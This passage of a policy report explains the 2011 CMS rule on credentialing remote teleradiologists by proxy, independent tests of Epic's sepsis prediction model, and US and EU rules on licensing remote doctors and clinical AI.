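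The insurer also keeps the money whenever a patient with a good case gives up. "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" said Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, explaining the economics to ProPublica. Regulators could weaken that incentive by requiring an insurer that loses an appeal to recheck similar denials. This would be fairly easy with PxDx, because it applies the same rule to every claim with the same pair of codes. When the independent reviewer found van Terheyden's test necessary, Cigna could have searched for other patients it had refused for the same reason.

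## The 2011 US rule on vetting remote doctors by proxy

A hospital that buys overnight readings of scans has to decide whether to trust radiologists chosen by another company. Until 2011, Medicare expected the hospital to vet each of these radiologists as thoroughly as a doctor who would work on its wards. That year, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began letting hospitals rely on the supplier's vetting decisions, on condition that they report the remote doctors' mistakes to the supplier.

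### Hundreds of doctors to vet

To take part in Medicare, a hospital must meet standards called conditions of participation. Under the old standards, its governing body could grant privileges only on the advice of its medical staff, the organised body of doctors who practise there. The medical staff first had to examine each applicant's credentials. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs* (2011), which contains CMS's final rule, acknowledges that these standards took no account of doctors who worked only at a distance. A remote specialist needed privileges at their home hospital and at each hospital they served, as CMS explained in *Medicare Finalizes a New Rule for Telemedicine Services* (2011).

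In June 2005, Nighthawk had 30 radiologists and served 693 hospitals, according to American Medical News (2005). If every radiologist had privileges at every hospital, those hospitals would have kept 20,790 files on 30 people. The company later grew to 122 radiologists and more than 1,350 hospitals, according to Radiology Business' *NightHawk Offers Model for QA*, which would bring the total to almost 165,000 files. The true numbers may have been lower, since a company can assign only some of its radiologists to each hospital. But most of the work was repetitive, because each hospital checked the same licences and diplomas.

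Small hospitals also often had no one qualified to judge remote specialists. For example, a hospital that needed a remote neurologist because it had none of its own had no neurologist to assess the applicants. A large academic medical centre might offer a small hospital hundreds of specialists, any of whom could be on duty when the hospital called.

### The Joint Commission's shortcut

The Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits hospitals, already allowed vetting by proxy. In 2001 it required the patient's hospital to credential remote practitioners, and in 2003 it introduced a proxy option, according to the Arizona Telemedicine Program's *Telehealth Credentialing Challenges* (2019). Under this option, one accredited institution could accept another's privileging decisions after a much shorter process of its own. Dale Alverson, then president of the American Telemedicine Association,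 said in *CMS to ease burden on credentialing, privileging of telemedicine providers* that vetting by proxy made sense because it spared the smaller hospital from vetting every possible remote doctor.

CMS disagreed and said that remote practitioners had to meet the same requirements as other practitioners. But by law, Medicare treated any hospital the Commission accredited as meeting its conditions, so a hospital could break Medicare's rule on privileging and still count as compliant. When state inspectors found a hospital doing this, CMS made it change its policy, but the inspectors did not routinely check privileging at most accredited hospitals.

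In 2008 Congress ended the Commission's automatic recognition, effective 15 July 2010. From that date the Commission would have to enforce Medicare's conditions, and *New Medicare Proposed Rule on Telemedicine and Practitioner Credentialing* (Manthei, 2010) warned that the Commission could no longer permit privileging by proxy. Hospitals that had relied on this practice had to either vet large numbers of remote doctors quickly or cancel their services. CMS proposed a new rule seven weeks before the deadline and gave the Commission until that rule took effect to bring its standards into line.

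The proposal let a hospital rely on another organization's vetting of remote doctors only if that organization was a hospital that took part in Medicare, which excluded the teleradiology companies. Kenneth Davis, a lawyer, said in Radiology Business' *Proposed CMS Credentialing Rule Sideswipes Teleradiology Providers* that this "eviscerates the utility of this rule" for teleradiology, where most hospitals relied on their supplier's vetting. Thomas Greeson, the lawyer whose clients had included Nighthawk, asked whether the first hospital to vet a radiologist would agree to provide credentials to hospitals 2 through 99.

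CMS received 113 comments. Most supported the change, and the most common complaint was that it did not go far enough. CMS published the final rule on 5 May 2011, and it took effect two months later. The final rule extended the change to the companies. The Joint Commission welcomed the rule as upholding the commission's own practice, according to HealthExec's *Joint Commission lauds CMS telemedicine revision*.

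### What the hospital must secure from the supplier

The hospital still grants the privileges itself, and its records must show a decision for each remote doctor. The rule changes the basis for that decision by letting the medical staff rely on the supplier's vetting when they recommend a doctor.

To use this option, the hospital needs a written agreement with the supplier. CMS's December 2011 instructions to inspectors, *Revised Appendix A, Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals, and Revised Appendix W* (2011), add that the agreement may not force the hospital to rely on the supplier's decisions, so a hospital that has doubts about one radiologist can vet that person in the traditional way. CMS also expects a hospital that relies on another hospital's vetting to be able to see any doctor's complete file on request.

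The supplier must vet its doctors at least as strictly as Medicare requires hospitals to. A hospital's criteria for choosing doctors must include character, competence, training, experience and judgment, and it may not base privileges solely on certification by a specialty board. Advertising radiologists as American board-certified therefore does not show that a company vets them properly.

Each doctor must hold privileges at the supplier, which must give the hospital a current list of those privileges. The agreement must specify how the supplier will keep the list up to date, but the federal rule sets no deadline for updates. New York's version, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the supplying hospital to report any suspension, revocation or limitation of privileges immediately. Without such a term, another hospital's list could still include a radiologist whom the supplier had suspended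 the day before.

The doctor must also hold a licence issued or recognised by the patient's state. The word "recognised" allows for agreements between states, which CMS neither endorsed nor prohibited.

Finally, the hospital must review how each remote doctor performs and send the results to the supplier for its own periodic appraisal. The results must include at least every complaint about the doctor and every adverse event that results from the remote service. The supplier needs this information because its radiologist sees a scan for a few minutes, while the hospital may find out what happened to the patient. CMS says its original proposal also covered adverse events that "could have resulted" from the service, but the final text omits those words, so a wrong reading that a colleague corrects before it does harm probably falls outside the minimum.

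The federal rule does not say how often the hospital must carry out this review. New York requires one at least every two years.

### Control through the hospital's contract

CMS could inspect a supplying hospital that took part in Medicare, but it had no authority over teleradiology companies and did not approve the programmes that accredited them. It called this lack of oversight the most significant challenge in extending the rule to those companies.

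The rule made the hospital responsible for the company's work. Their agreement must describe the company as the hospital's contractor and require it to work in a way that lets the hospital meet Medicare's conditions. An older regulation already held hospitals responsible for services they contracted out. If the company vets its radiologists badly, the hospital may therefore be violating the conditions of its own participation in Medicare. Hospitals thus have a strong reason to choose a company carefully, and the company has a reason to satisfy them.

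The rule refers to doctors "employed by" the company. This could have left a loophole, since Nighthawk's radiologists were independent contractors, but CMS told inspectors to read the phrase as covering any doctor the company uses.

Inspectors ask the hospital for the agreement, the current list of doctors and evidence of written feedback. They also ask how the hospital knows that the company's vetting is good enough, but they do not check the vetting themselves. This leaves the hospital to check it, though it may have chosen the proxy option because it lacked the staff or expertise to judge remote specialists. A small rural hospital would also have had little leverage over Nighthawk, which in 2007 served 26% of all US hospitals, according to NightHawk Radiology Holdings' *Form 10-K*. The hospital could end the contract, but might then have no one to read its scans that night.

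Hospitals do have some independent information under proxy arrangements. *New Telehealth Board Supports Credentialing by Proxy* reports that they receive a "skinny file" on each doctor, which they must review, and that they must also make the applicable checks of federal databases, including the National Practitioner Data Bank, which records malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. These checks can reveal past trouble but are much less useful for judging current skill.

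CMS was more cautious about companies in the rules for critical access hospitals, a Medicare category of small, mostly rural hospitals. The 2011 rule allowed another hospital that supplied remote doctors to evaluate the quality of their work for the critical access hospital, but required an outside body to do so if a company supplied them. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Condition of participation* still gave May 2011 as the date of the last amendment to the main conditions for these hospitals.

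A regulator could use hospital contracts in the same way to control AI vendors over which it has no direct authority. But another institution's approval is worth less for a program than for a doctor. A radiologist has the same training, licence and disciplinary record at every hospital, but a program may be less accurate on a different hospital's scanners and patients, and the vendor may replace it with a new version after the hospital approves it. A hospital could accept another institution's review of the vendor, but the program would still need to be tested on the hospital's own scans, as Oxipit does before ChestLink goes live. The hospital would also need a current list of versions, for the same reason it needs a current list of doctors.

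### Why informal advice is exempt

Some commenters asked CMS to exempt doctors who advised an emergency department by video or who acted only as consultants. CMS refused a general exemption but said that privileging does not apply to informal advice between doctors, often called a "curbside consult". For example, an emergency doctor may phone a friend at another hospital about a puzzling case, and the friend does not need privileges at the patient's hospital.

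CMS reasoned that the friend is giving the emergency doctor an opinion, which the doctor may or may not use, and is not providing a clinical service to the patient. The emergency doctor already has privileges and remains responsible for the decision. Doctors have such conversations all the time, and CMS thought the conversations probably made care safer. If the friend needed weeks of vetting first, the emergency doctor would not call.

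A remote radiologist does need privileges, because the treating doctor has formally requested a reading. But the formality of a request is a poor guide to how much the answer matters. A treating doctor might ignore a formal report yet base a patient's treatment on a friend's remark over the telephone. The feedback duty also applies only to doctors with privileges at the hospital, so an informal adviser who makes a mistake may never hear about it.

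The exemption covers people, but its reasoning is also useful for thinking about software. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a case knows they have asked and can ignore the answer, as with a phone call to a friend. A program that drafts a report on every X-ray is closer to a formal consultation. The radiologist can reject the draft, but the hospital has arranged for one to be produced for every patient, whether or not the radiologist wants it. A triage program is even less like informal advice, because the treating doctor may not know that it has affected the order in which the radiologist reads the scans.

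### The objections and CMS's replies

Two commenters opposed privileging by proxy altogether. One predicted that governing bodies would use it to bypass their own medical staff and to pressure local doctors by threatening to replace them with remote ones. The local medical staff would no longer have to judge whether each applicant was qualified.

CMS replied that the new process was optional. It also pointed out that accredited hospitals had used proxies for several years, long enough for such problems to appear, and said it knew of no evidence that they had. This is weak reassurance, because CMS admits in the same document that most of these hospitals' privileging was not routinely inspected, and a governing body that used proxies to bypass its own doctors would have been unlikely to report itself.

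Others warned of legal risk, and one wanted CMS to prescribe contract terms on liability. CMS considered liability beyond the scope of the rule and left hospitals and suppliers to settle it. A hospital can, however, be liable for choosing its doctors carelessly. CMS also declined to require patients' consent to remote readings, because hospitals do not typically ask for consent when a radiologist on site reads a scan.

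The concern about relying on the supplier remains. In *The Joint Commission Expands Data Sources for Telehealth Credentialing by Proxy*, Heather Pfeffer, a claims manager at the insurer Beazley, advised hospitals not to assume that the other institution had checked everything, noting that some licensing and regulatory standards differ between states.

Many hospitals did not use the new option. In a 2017 survey by the law firm Foley & Lardner, only 33% of the hospitals and provider groups that responded vetted remote doctors by proxy. The firm's *Telemedicine Credentialing by Proxy* estimated that this could cut the wait for a remote service to start from several months to several days. One obstacle was that the Joint Commission accepted a supplier's vetting only if it had accredited both the supplier and the hospital. In 2021 it also began to accept vetting by suppliers enrolled in Medicare.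 Foley & Lardner welcomed the change in *Credentialing by Proxy*.

HealthStream's *A Deep Dive into CredentialStream's Credentialing by Proxy (CBP) Features* reports that by 2023, 51.7% of respondents to another survey vetted remote practitioners by proxy. HealthStream sells software for this kind of vetting, and the two surveys may have reached quite different hospitals, so they are only rough evidence that the practice grew.

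### How much feedback suppliers receive

CMS estimated that each hospital would send about 32 performance reviews a year under the feedback duty, each taking an hour of staff time, at a total cost of $1,088. At that rate, a hospital with 300 remote specialists would report on only about one in nine of them each year.

Hospitals have at least created forms for reporting problems. UCLA Health's *Credentialing Privileging Telehealth Practitioners* includes one for sending complaints and adverse events to the supplying institution. But hospitals may not use these forms, and CMS's instructions to inspectors set no minimum number of reports. The teleradiology companies' own records are better evidence of how much feedback they receive.

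*Systematic survey of discrepancy rates in an international teleradiology service* (Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2011) covers a year of readings from the practice of Kalyanpur, one of the researchers. The practice compared its preliminary reports with the final reports of the hospitals' radiologists. A larger study used the records of Virtual Radiologic, whose customers could choose to report disagreements, which the company then classified. Applied Radiology's *Discrepancies Found Among 5.9 Million Radiological Examinations* gives the totals. Both companies recorded far fewer errors than the German and Nottingham hospitals.

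| Readings | How errors came to light | All disagreements or errors | Important ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| German overnight network | Systematic review | 17% | 6% |
| Nottingham | Systematic review | 14.5% | 5.6% |
| Kalyanpur's practice, 2008 | Comparison with final reports, with limited feedback | 0.18% | Less than 0.18% |
| Virtual Radiologic, 2012–2016 | Voluntary reports from customers | 0.44% | 0.14% |

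Some of the difference must be real, because trainees wrote most of the German and Nottingham reports. Erly and colleagues' 2% for remotely read head CTs is a fairer comparison. If Virtual Radiologic's true rate of major errors were also 2%, its customers would have reported only about one in 14 of them. This estimate is rough, because the company also read many other kinds of scan and may have defined major errors more strictly. Agrawal and colleagues also suspected that hospitals were underreporting errors, especially minor ones. After statistically estimating the missing reports, they still put the rate of clinically significant errors below 1%.

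These figures do not show that hospitals broke the rule. The 2008 readings came before it, and a hospital can meet the minimum without reporting an error that did no harm. But suppliers also need to hear about harmless errors, because a radiologist who often misses small fractures may miss many before a patient is hurt.

With software, hospitals could send much more feedback without anyone having to fill in a form. Northwestern's hospitals already kept each AI draft alongside the radiologist's final report, and a contract could require a hospital to send the vendor the differences between the two, with patients' identities removed. The vendor would still learn only about the mistakes that radiologists noticed.

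In 2007, 90% of Nighthawk's readings were still preliminary. Remote final readings get no second reading in the morning, so they produce much less feedback, and a hospital may learn of a mistake only from a complaint or a later scan.

A later scan exposed such a mistake in the veterans' health system, which has its own national teleradiology programme and its own rules for reviewing errors. In January 2024 one of the programme's radiologists read a patient's CT scan and reported no suspicious lesions. Two months later, a hospital outside the system scanned the patient again and found signs of what proved to be prostate cancer that had spread. The first radiologist then reread the January scan and found multiple lesions, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Veterans Health Administration's National Teleradiology Program* (2025).

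Colleagues in the programme review 100 of each radiologist's readings a year, and they had found no deficiencies in this radiologist's work between August 2023 and March 2024. Across the programme, reviewers checked more than 32,000 readings in a year and found 63 concerning. An error rate of 3%, the low end of the usual estimate, would have meant about 960 errors. Many of those would have been too minor to cause concern, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the reviewers were lenient.

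The patient's hospital told the programme about the error in April 2024. The department's policy allows 120 days for a formal peer review once someone has decided one is needed. The hospital took more than nine months, because the programme's documents gave conflicting instructions about who should do the review and the programme had no committee that could do it. The radiologist had resigned long before the hospital finished.

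## A sepsis prediction score built into hospital record software

Under CMS's 2011 rule, a hospital that relies on another organisation's vetting must still make its own decision about each remote doctor. No such rule covers the prediction programs that come with a hospital's electronic record system. One of these programs, from Epic Systems, estimates which patients are about to develop sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Independent researchers have tested it repeatedly, and in their early tests it performed much worse than in Epic's own.

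### How the record becomes an alert

Hospitals want early warning of sepsis because the condition is hard to recognise as it develops and dangerous to treat late. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Federal agencies also judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates.

Epic's model gives every adult patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. It uses information that staff have already recorded, such as vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medication. The current version has 66 inputs (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A score of 60 means a higher risk of sepsis than a score of 40, but not a 60% chance of it. An alert prompts the doctor to consider treatment only when the score passes a threshold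 that the hospital has set.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

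Hundreds of hospitals turned the model on. It was easy for Epic's customers to adopt because they already kept their records in Epic's software and did not have to connect another company's product. These customers made up 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Few hospitals seem to have checked Epic's figures first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients.

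### The 2021 test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patient records at the University of Michigan's health system. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The study used a definition of sepsis close to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63.

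At the study's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709, or two-thirds of all sepsis cases. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh argued that such a model learns to find the cases doctors have already noticed, at about the time they notice them, although doctors miss some cases. The model also used antibiotics as an input. The score could therefore rise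 because a doctor already suspected sepsis, and the doctor might then take the alert as independent confirmation. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. That is probably fair, since the AUC was 0.83 at another hospital where researchers identified sepsis from diagnostic codes. So a hospital could have confirmed Epic's figures using Epic's method and still have installed a poor warning system.

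Most other independent results were also disappointing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. TechTarget reports that a review by researchers at Northwell Health put the model's average AUC at 0.65. The best result was at the hospital with the AUC of 0.83, where the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced the alert. But that study compared patients before and after the change and relied on billing codes, so the fall may only reflect staff looking harder for sepsis and recording more mild cases.

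### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which addressed much of this criticism. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ damage. A hospital can also retrain the model on data from its own patients. At Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, for example, Epic specified the model's structure and inputs, and the hospital system trained it on about 250,000 of its patient encounters.

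Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version at four health systems, including Michigan, that had retrained it and were already using it for alerts. Dutta and colleagues at Mass General Brigham and Tuttle and colleagues at Tufts Medicine ran it with the scores hidden from clinicians. Tufts did not retrain it locally. The table compares the results with those of the 2021 study. The 2026 studies reported results at several thresholds, and the figures here are for those at which the new version caught about 60% of cases.

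| Where and when | Version | Retrained locally | Hospital encounters | AUC | Cases caught | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | No | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2 | Yes | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2 | Yes | 198,494 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2 | No | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

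The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84 when Wong, Currey and colleagues ran it on the same patients at the four health systems. But about three-quarters or more of the patients the new version flagged still did not have sepsis, and none of the three studies measured whether it saved lives.

The figures also depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 from the same patients' scores, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. Researchers usually check whether a patient's score passed the threshold at some point before sepsis began, but staff have to respond to individual alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues at Tufts instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false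 alerts for every correct one.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. In a simulation at Tufts, muting alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one. A hospital can therefore make a reasonably good model nearly useless through an alert setting that no vendor's accuracy figure covers.

### Compared with a remote doctor vetted by proxy

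A teleradiology company that vets its own radiologists has an interest in approving them, just as Epic had an interest in a favourable evaluation of its own model. But a hospital that relies on the company can also check independent evidence, such as the radiologist's state licence and record of malpractice payments. Hospitals had little independent evidence about the sepsis model during its first three years.

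The original version of Epic's model also performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Even with the revised and retrained model, one hospital could not safely copy another's settings. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, needed 37. At the threshold of 25 that Epic recommended for initial evaluation, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at the other three health systems, which would also have had more false alarms.

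In August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released the new version of its model, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one. In teleradiology, by contrast, a remote doctor who loses privileges at the supplier should be removed from the list that the hospital receives. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that Epic's original model performed worse than the new version at every site and every threshold. Hospitals may have delayed because switching takes work. Mass General Brigham, for example, had to match each of the model's inputs to its own records before it could begin training.

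The biggest gap is in reporting failures. Hospitals have a federal duty to report failures by remote doctors, but no comparable duty to tell Epic when its model misses a patient's sepsis, and staff may not realise that it did. Michigan's results reached other hospitals through a medical journal about 20 months after the last patient in the study was admitted.

A hospital could collect this information more easily for the model than for a radiologist, because its record system already stores the scores. It could list every patient who developed sepsis, look up each one's highest score before the sepsis developed, and count how many passed the threshold. Even small hospitals would have enough cases. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals together recorded 102 cases in five and a half months, which suggests about 110 a year at each. With that many, a hospital could measure the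 share of cases the model catches to within about nine percentage points, and could distinguish a model that catches a third of them from one that catches 60%. A small hospital would probably need help with the analysis, but the vendor could build the report into its software.

### Rules on disclosure

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record software, issued a federal rule called HTI-1 that required vendors to tell hospitals more about their prediction tools. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Vendors had to give users plain-language information on 31 points, including who developed and paid for each tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and when hospitals should not use it. They also had to manage each tool's risks. HIMSS's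 *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as 31 December 2024.

These disclosures alone would not have exposed the problems with Epic's original model, because the performance figures would still have come from Epic. But a careful reader could have seen that Epic had trained the model on billing codes from three health systems, and could have asked for a local test. The appendix *ONC HTI-1* describes an intake checklist that requires this information before a hospital accepts a clinical AI tool.

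Most of these requirements lasted less than two years. In October 2026 ONC issued a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, which will remove both the disclosure requirement and the duty to manage risks on 28 December 2026 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) says the changes are meant to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*), but it dropped only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). It kept requirements on privacy, security, usability and quality management. Developers will also no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor a model for declining accuracy, according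 to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. It is surely right about clinicians, since a nurse answering an alert has no use for a description of the training data. But a large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the disclosures were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label, which people read before they buy the food.

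A hospital can still require the same information in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking for it again with every update. A large academic centre can probably get it, but a small rural hospital has about as little leverage over Epic as it once had over Nighthawk.

### Device review and voluntary guidance

ONC's argument would be stronger if the FDA reviewed these tools before hospitals used them. Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that software counts as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alert. Hospitals had by then used Epic's model for four years without FDA authorisation, and they kept using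 it. The FDA has since authorised at least one other company's sepsis tool, so reviewing such software is feasible. But in January 2026 it revised its guidance to exclude more decision-support software from review, and it still does not review many of the tools built into record systems.

The Joint Commission tried to fill part of this gap in September 2025, when it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance asks hospitals to set up formal oversight of AI, find out how a vendor tested a tool and on which patients, and monitor the tool after they start using it. It also encourages them to report safety problems confidentially to independent bodies, which could share the lessons with other hospitals.

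These recommendations come close to the proxy rule's conditions, and the recommendation on local monitoring goes beyond them. Unlike those conditions, the recommendations are voluntary. A hospital that ignores them keeps its accreditation, and the guidance does not require Epic to answer a hospital's questions. The Commission has more influence than most bodies that issue guidance, because it could later turn the recommendations into accreditation standards.

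*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their record system. Of these hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using predictive models without having tested their accuracy locally. Hospitals with healthier finances and those in larger systems were more likely to test.

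Even the 61% may be too high, because hospitals reported their own testing and could count a brief check of one model. A hospital also cannot be sure it has tested all its predictive tools without a complete list of them. That list is harder to compile than a list of remote radiologists, who must each apply for privileges.

### Updates and shared flaws

A radiologist whom a hospital approves in January will have much the same skills in June, but a vendor can replace a model overnight. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, a new version of Epic's model replaced the old one, and nothing else about how staff worked with the alerts changed. A nurse could have kept answering sepsis alerts without knowing that a different model was producing them. The hospitals knew about the change because they had retrained the model, and the new version was better, but staff would have been just as unlikely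 to notice a change for the worse.

A hospital's approval should therefore apply only to a particular version. Before switching, the hospital can run the new version silently while the old one still produces the alerts. Tufts recorded 1,049 sepsis cases in 11 weeks of silent running, so a large hospital system can do this within a few months. A smaller one would need longer, or could use another hospital's results and confirm them with fewer cases of its own.

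A model can also become less reliable without any update, because the patients change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Some of the alerts may have been accurate, since many of these patients were extremely ill. The nurses would have had much less to report if the pandemic had instead caused the model to issue few alerts.

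A weakness in a model's design can affect every hospital that uses it, whereas a radiologist's weaknesses affect only the scans that radiologist reads. The new version of Epic's model, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025, cannot give reliable scores during a patient's first hour in hospital unless the result of a complete blood count is available. At Emory, 9.8% of sepsis cases began in that first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30.1% did. The researchers excluded these cases. If they had counted them as misses, the share of cases caught at Michigan would have been about 42%, not 60%. Many of these patients were presumably so ill on arrival that doctors did not need a score, but any hospital that is slow with blood tests will also lack reliable scores in the first hour.

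A flaw shared by many hospitals can do a lot of harm without being noticeable at any one of them. If a fault made the model miss one extra case every two months at each of the 731 hospitals, it would miss nearly 4,400 extra cases a year. A hospital with 110 cases a year would see six more misses than usual, which it could not distinguish from bad luck.

Pooling results would make such a fault much easier to find, and the vendor could then correct it for every customer. No one can do the same for a weakness that many radiologists share. Hospitals would not have to share patient records. In the 2026 study, each of the four health systems ran the same analysis on its own data, and the researchers combined only the results. Epic could ask all its customers to do this every year, and a regulator that licensed clinical AI could make doing so a condition of the licence.

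## Licences for remote doctors across borders, and proposals to license clinical AI

A hospital that turns down a remote radiologist protects only its own patients, while a licensing authority can stop the radiologist from treating anyone in its territory. When the radiologist and the patient are in different places, American states mostly give jurisdiction to the authority where the patient is, and European Union law gives it to the authority where the radiologist is. Researchers and state lawmakers now want to license clinical AI as well, though one company may write a program, a second may build it into a product and a third may run it in another country.

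### The patient's state or the reader's country

US law generally treats remote care as taking place where the patient is, so the doctor usually needs a licence from the patient's state, according to CCHP's *Cross-State Licensing*, a guide to telehealth rules. Alaska applies this even to visitors, so a doctor elsewhere whose patient is on holiday in Alaska needs an Alaska licence to treat them remotely, unless the doctor has already examined the patient in person or another exception applies.

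Many of the states' exceptions are for occasional work. Alabama, for example, does not require a licence from a doctor who treats patients there on fewer than ten days a year, or treats fewer than ten patients. That suits a specialist with a few former patients in Alabama, but a radiologist who reads for an Alabama hospital every night would reach the ten-day limit within two weeks. Florida exempts an outside doctor who advises a Florida professional with "ultimate authority" over the patient's diagnosis and care. A preliminary read might qualify if a Florida radiologist later reviews the scan and signs the report, but a final read would not.

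Eight states and Puerto Rico accept a registration, waiver or certificate in place of a full licence, according to *Comparison of States with Permanent Interstate Telemedicine (for Medical Board Licensees)* (2025). Doctors who register in Arizona must accept the state's power to discipline them, report any new restriction on their licence within five days and say each year how many Arizona patients they have treated. Florida requires registered doctors to have an agent in the state who can receive legal papers. Doctors who have agreed to such terms will find it hard to argue that the state has no authority over them.

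The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact helps doctors get several licences more quickly. By November 2025, 42 states, the District of Columbia and Guam had joined. The doctor's home state checks their qualifications and background and issues a letter that the other members accept, but each member still issues its own licence. Credentialing by proxy divides the work similarly. Federal law goes further for Department of Veterans Affairs clinicians, who need a licence from only one state to treat veterans by telemedicine in any state.

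The EU applies a rule similar to the veterans' rule across whole countries. Under its directive on cross-border care, a radiologist in Sweden who reads scans for a Spanish hospital answers to the Swedish authorities and does not have to register in Spain. The *ESR white paper on teleradiology* describes this rule, but the society wanted the patient's country to regulate the service instead. It also wanted common accreditation standards across the EU and recommended that teleradiologists take a European examination. When the paper appeared in 2014, no specific framework covered radiologists reading scans from outside the EU.

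Under the European rule, the authority that can discipline a radiologist will rarely hear from that radiologist's patients, because they live in another country. An American state board hears from its own residents, but its only power over a radiologist abroad may be its control of the licence. That power can still be strong, since an overseas radiologist who works only for American hospitals loses the job along with the licences.

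### The challenge to New Jersey's rule

In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's version of the patient-location rule in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (2026). Judge Hardiman wrote the opinion. The case concerns specialists who wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by telemedicine. Shannon MacDonald, a radiation oncologist in Massachusetts, had treated a boy, J.A., for a rare cancer when he was 18 months old. He has a scan every year in case the cancer returns. When a scan showed an abnormality while J.A. lived in New York, MacDonald was able to advise the family remotely. J.A. is now a teenager in New Jersey, where MacDonald has no licence. Paul Gardner, a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh, wanted to discuss treatment with New Jersey patients without making them travel.

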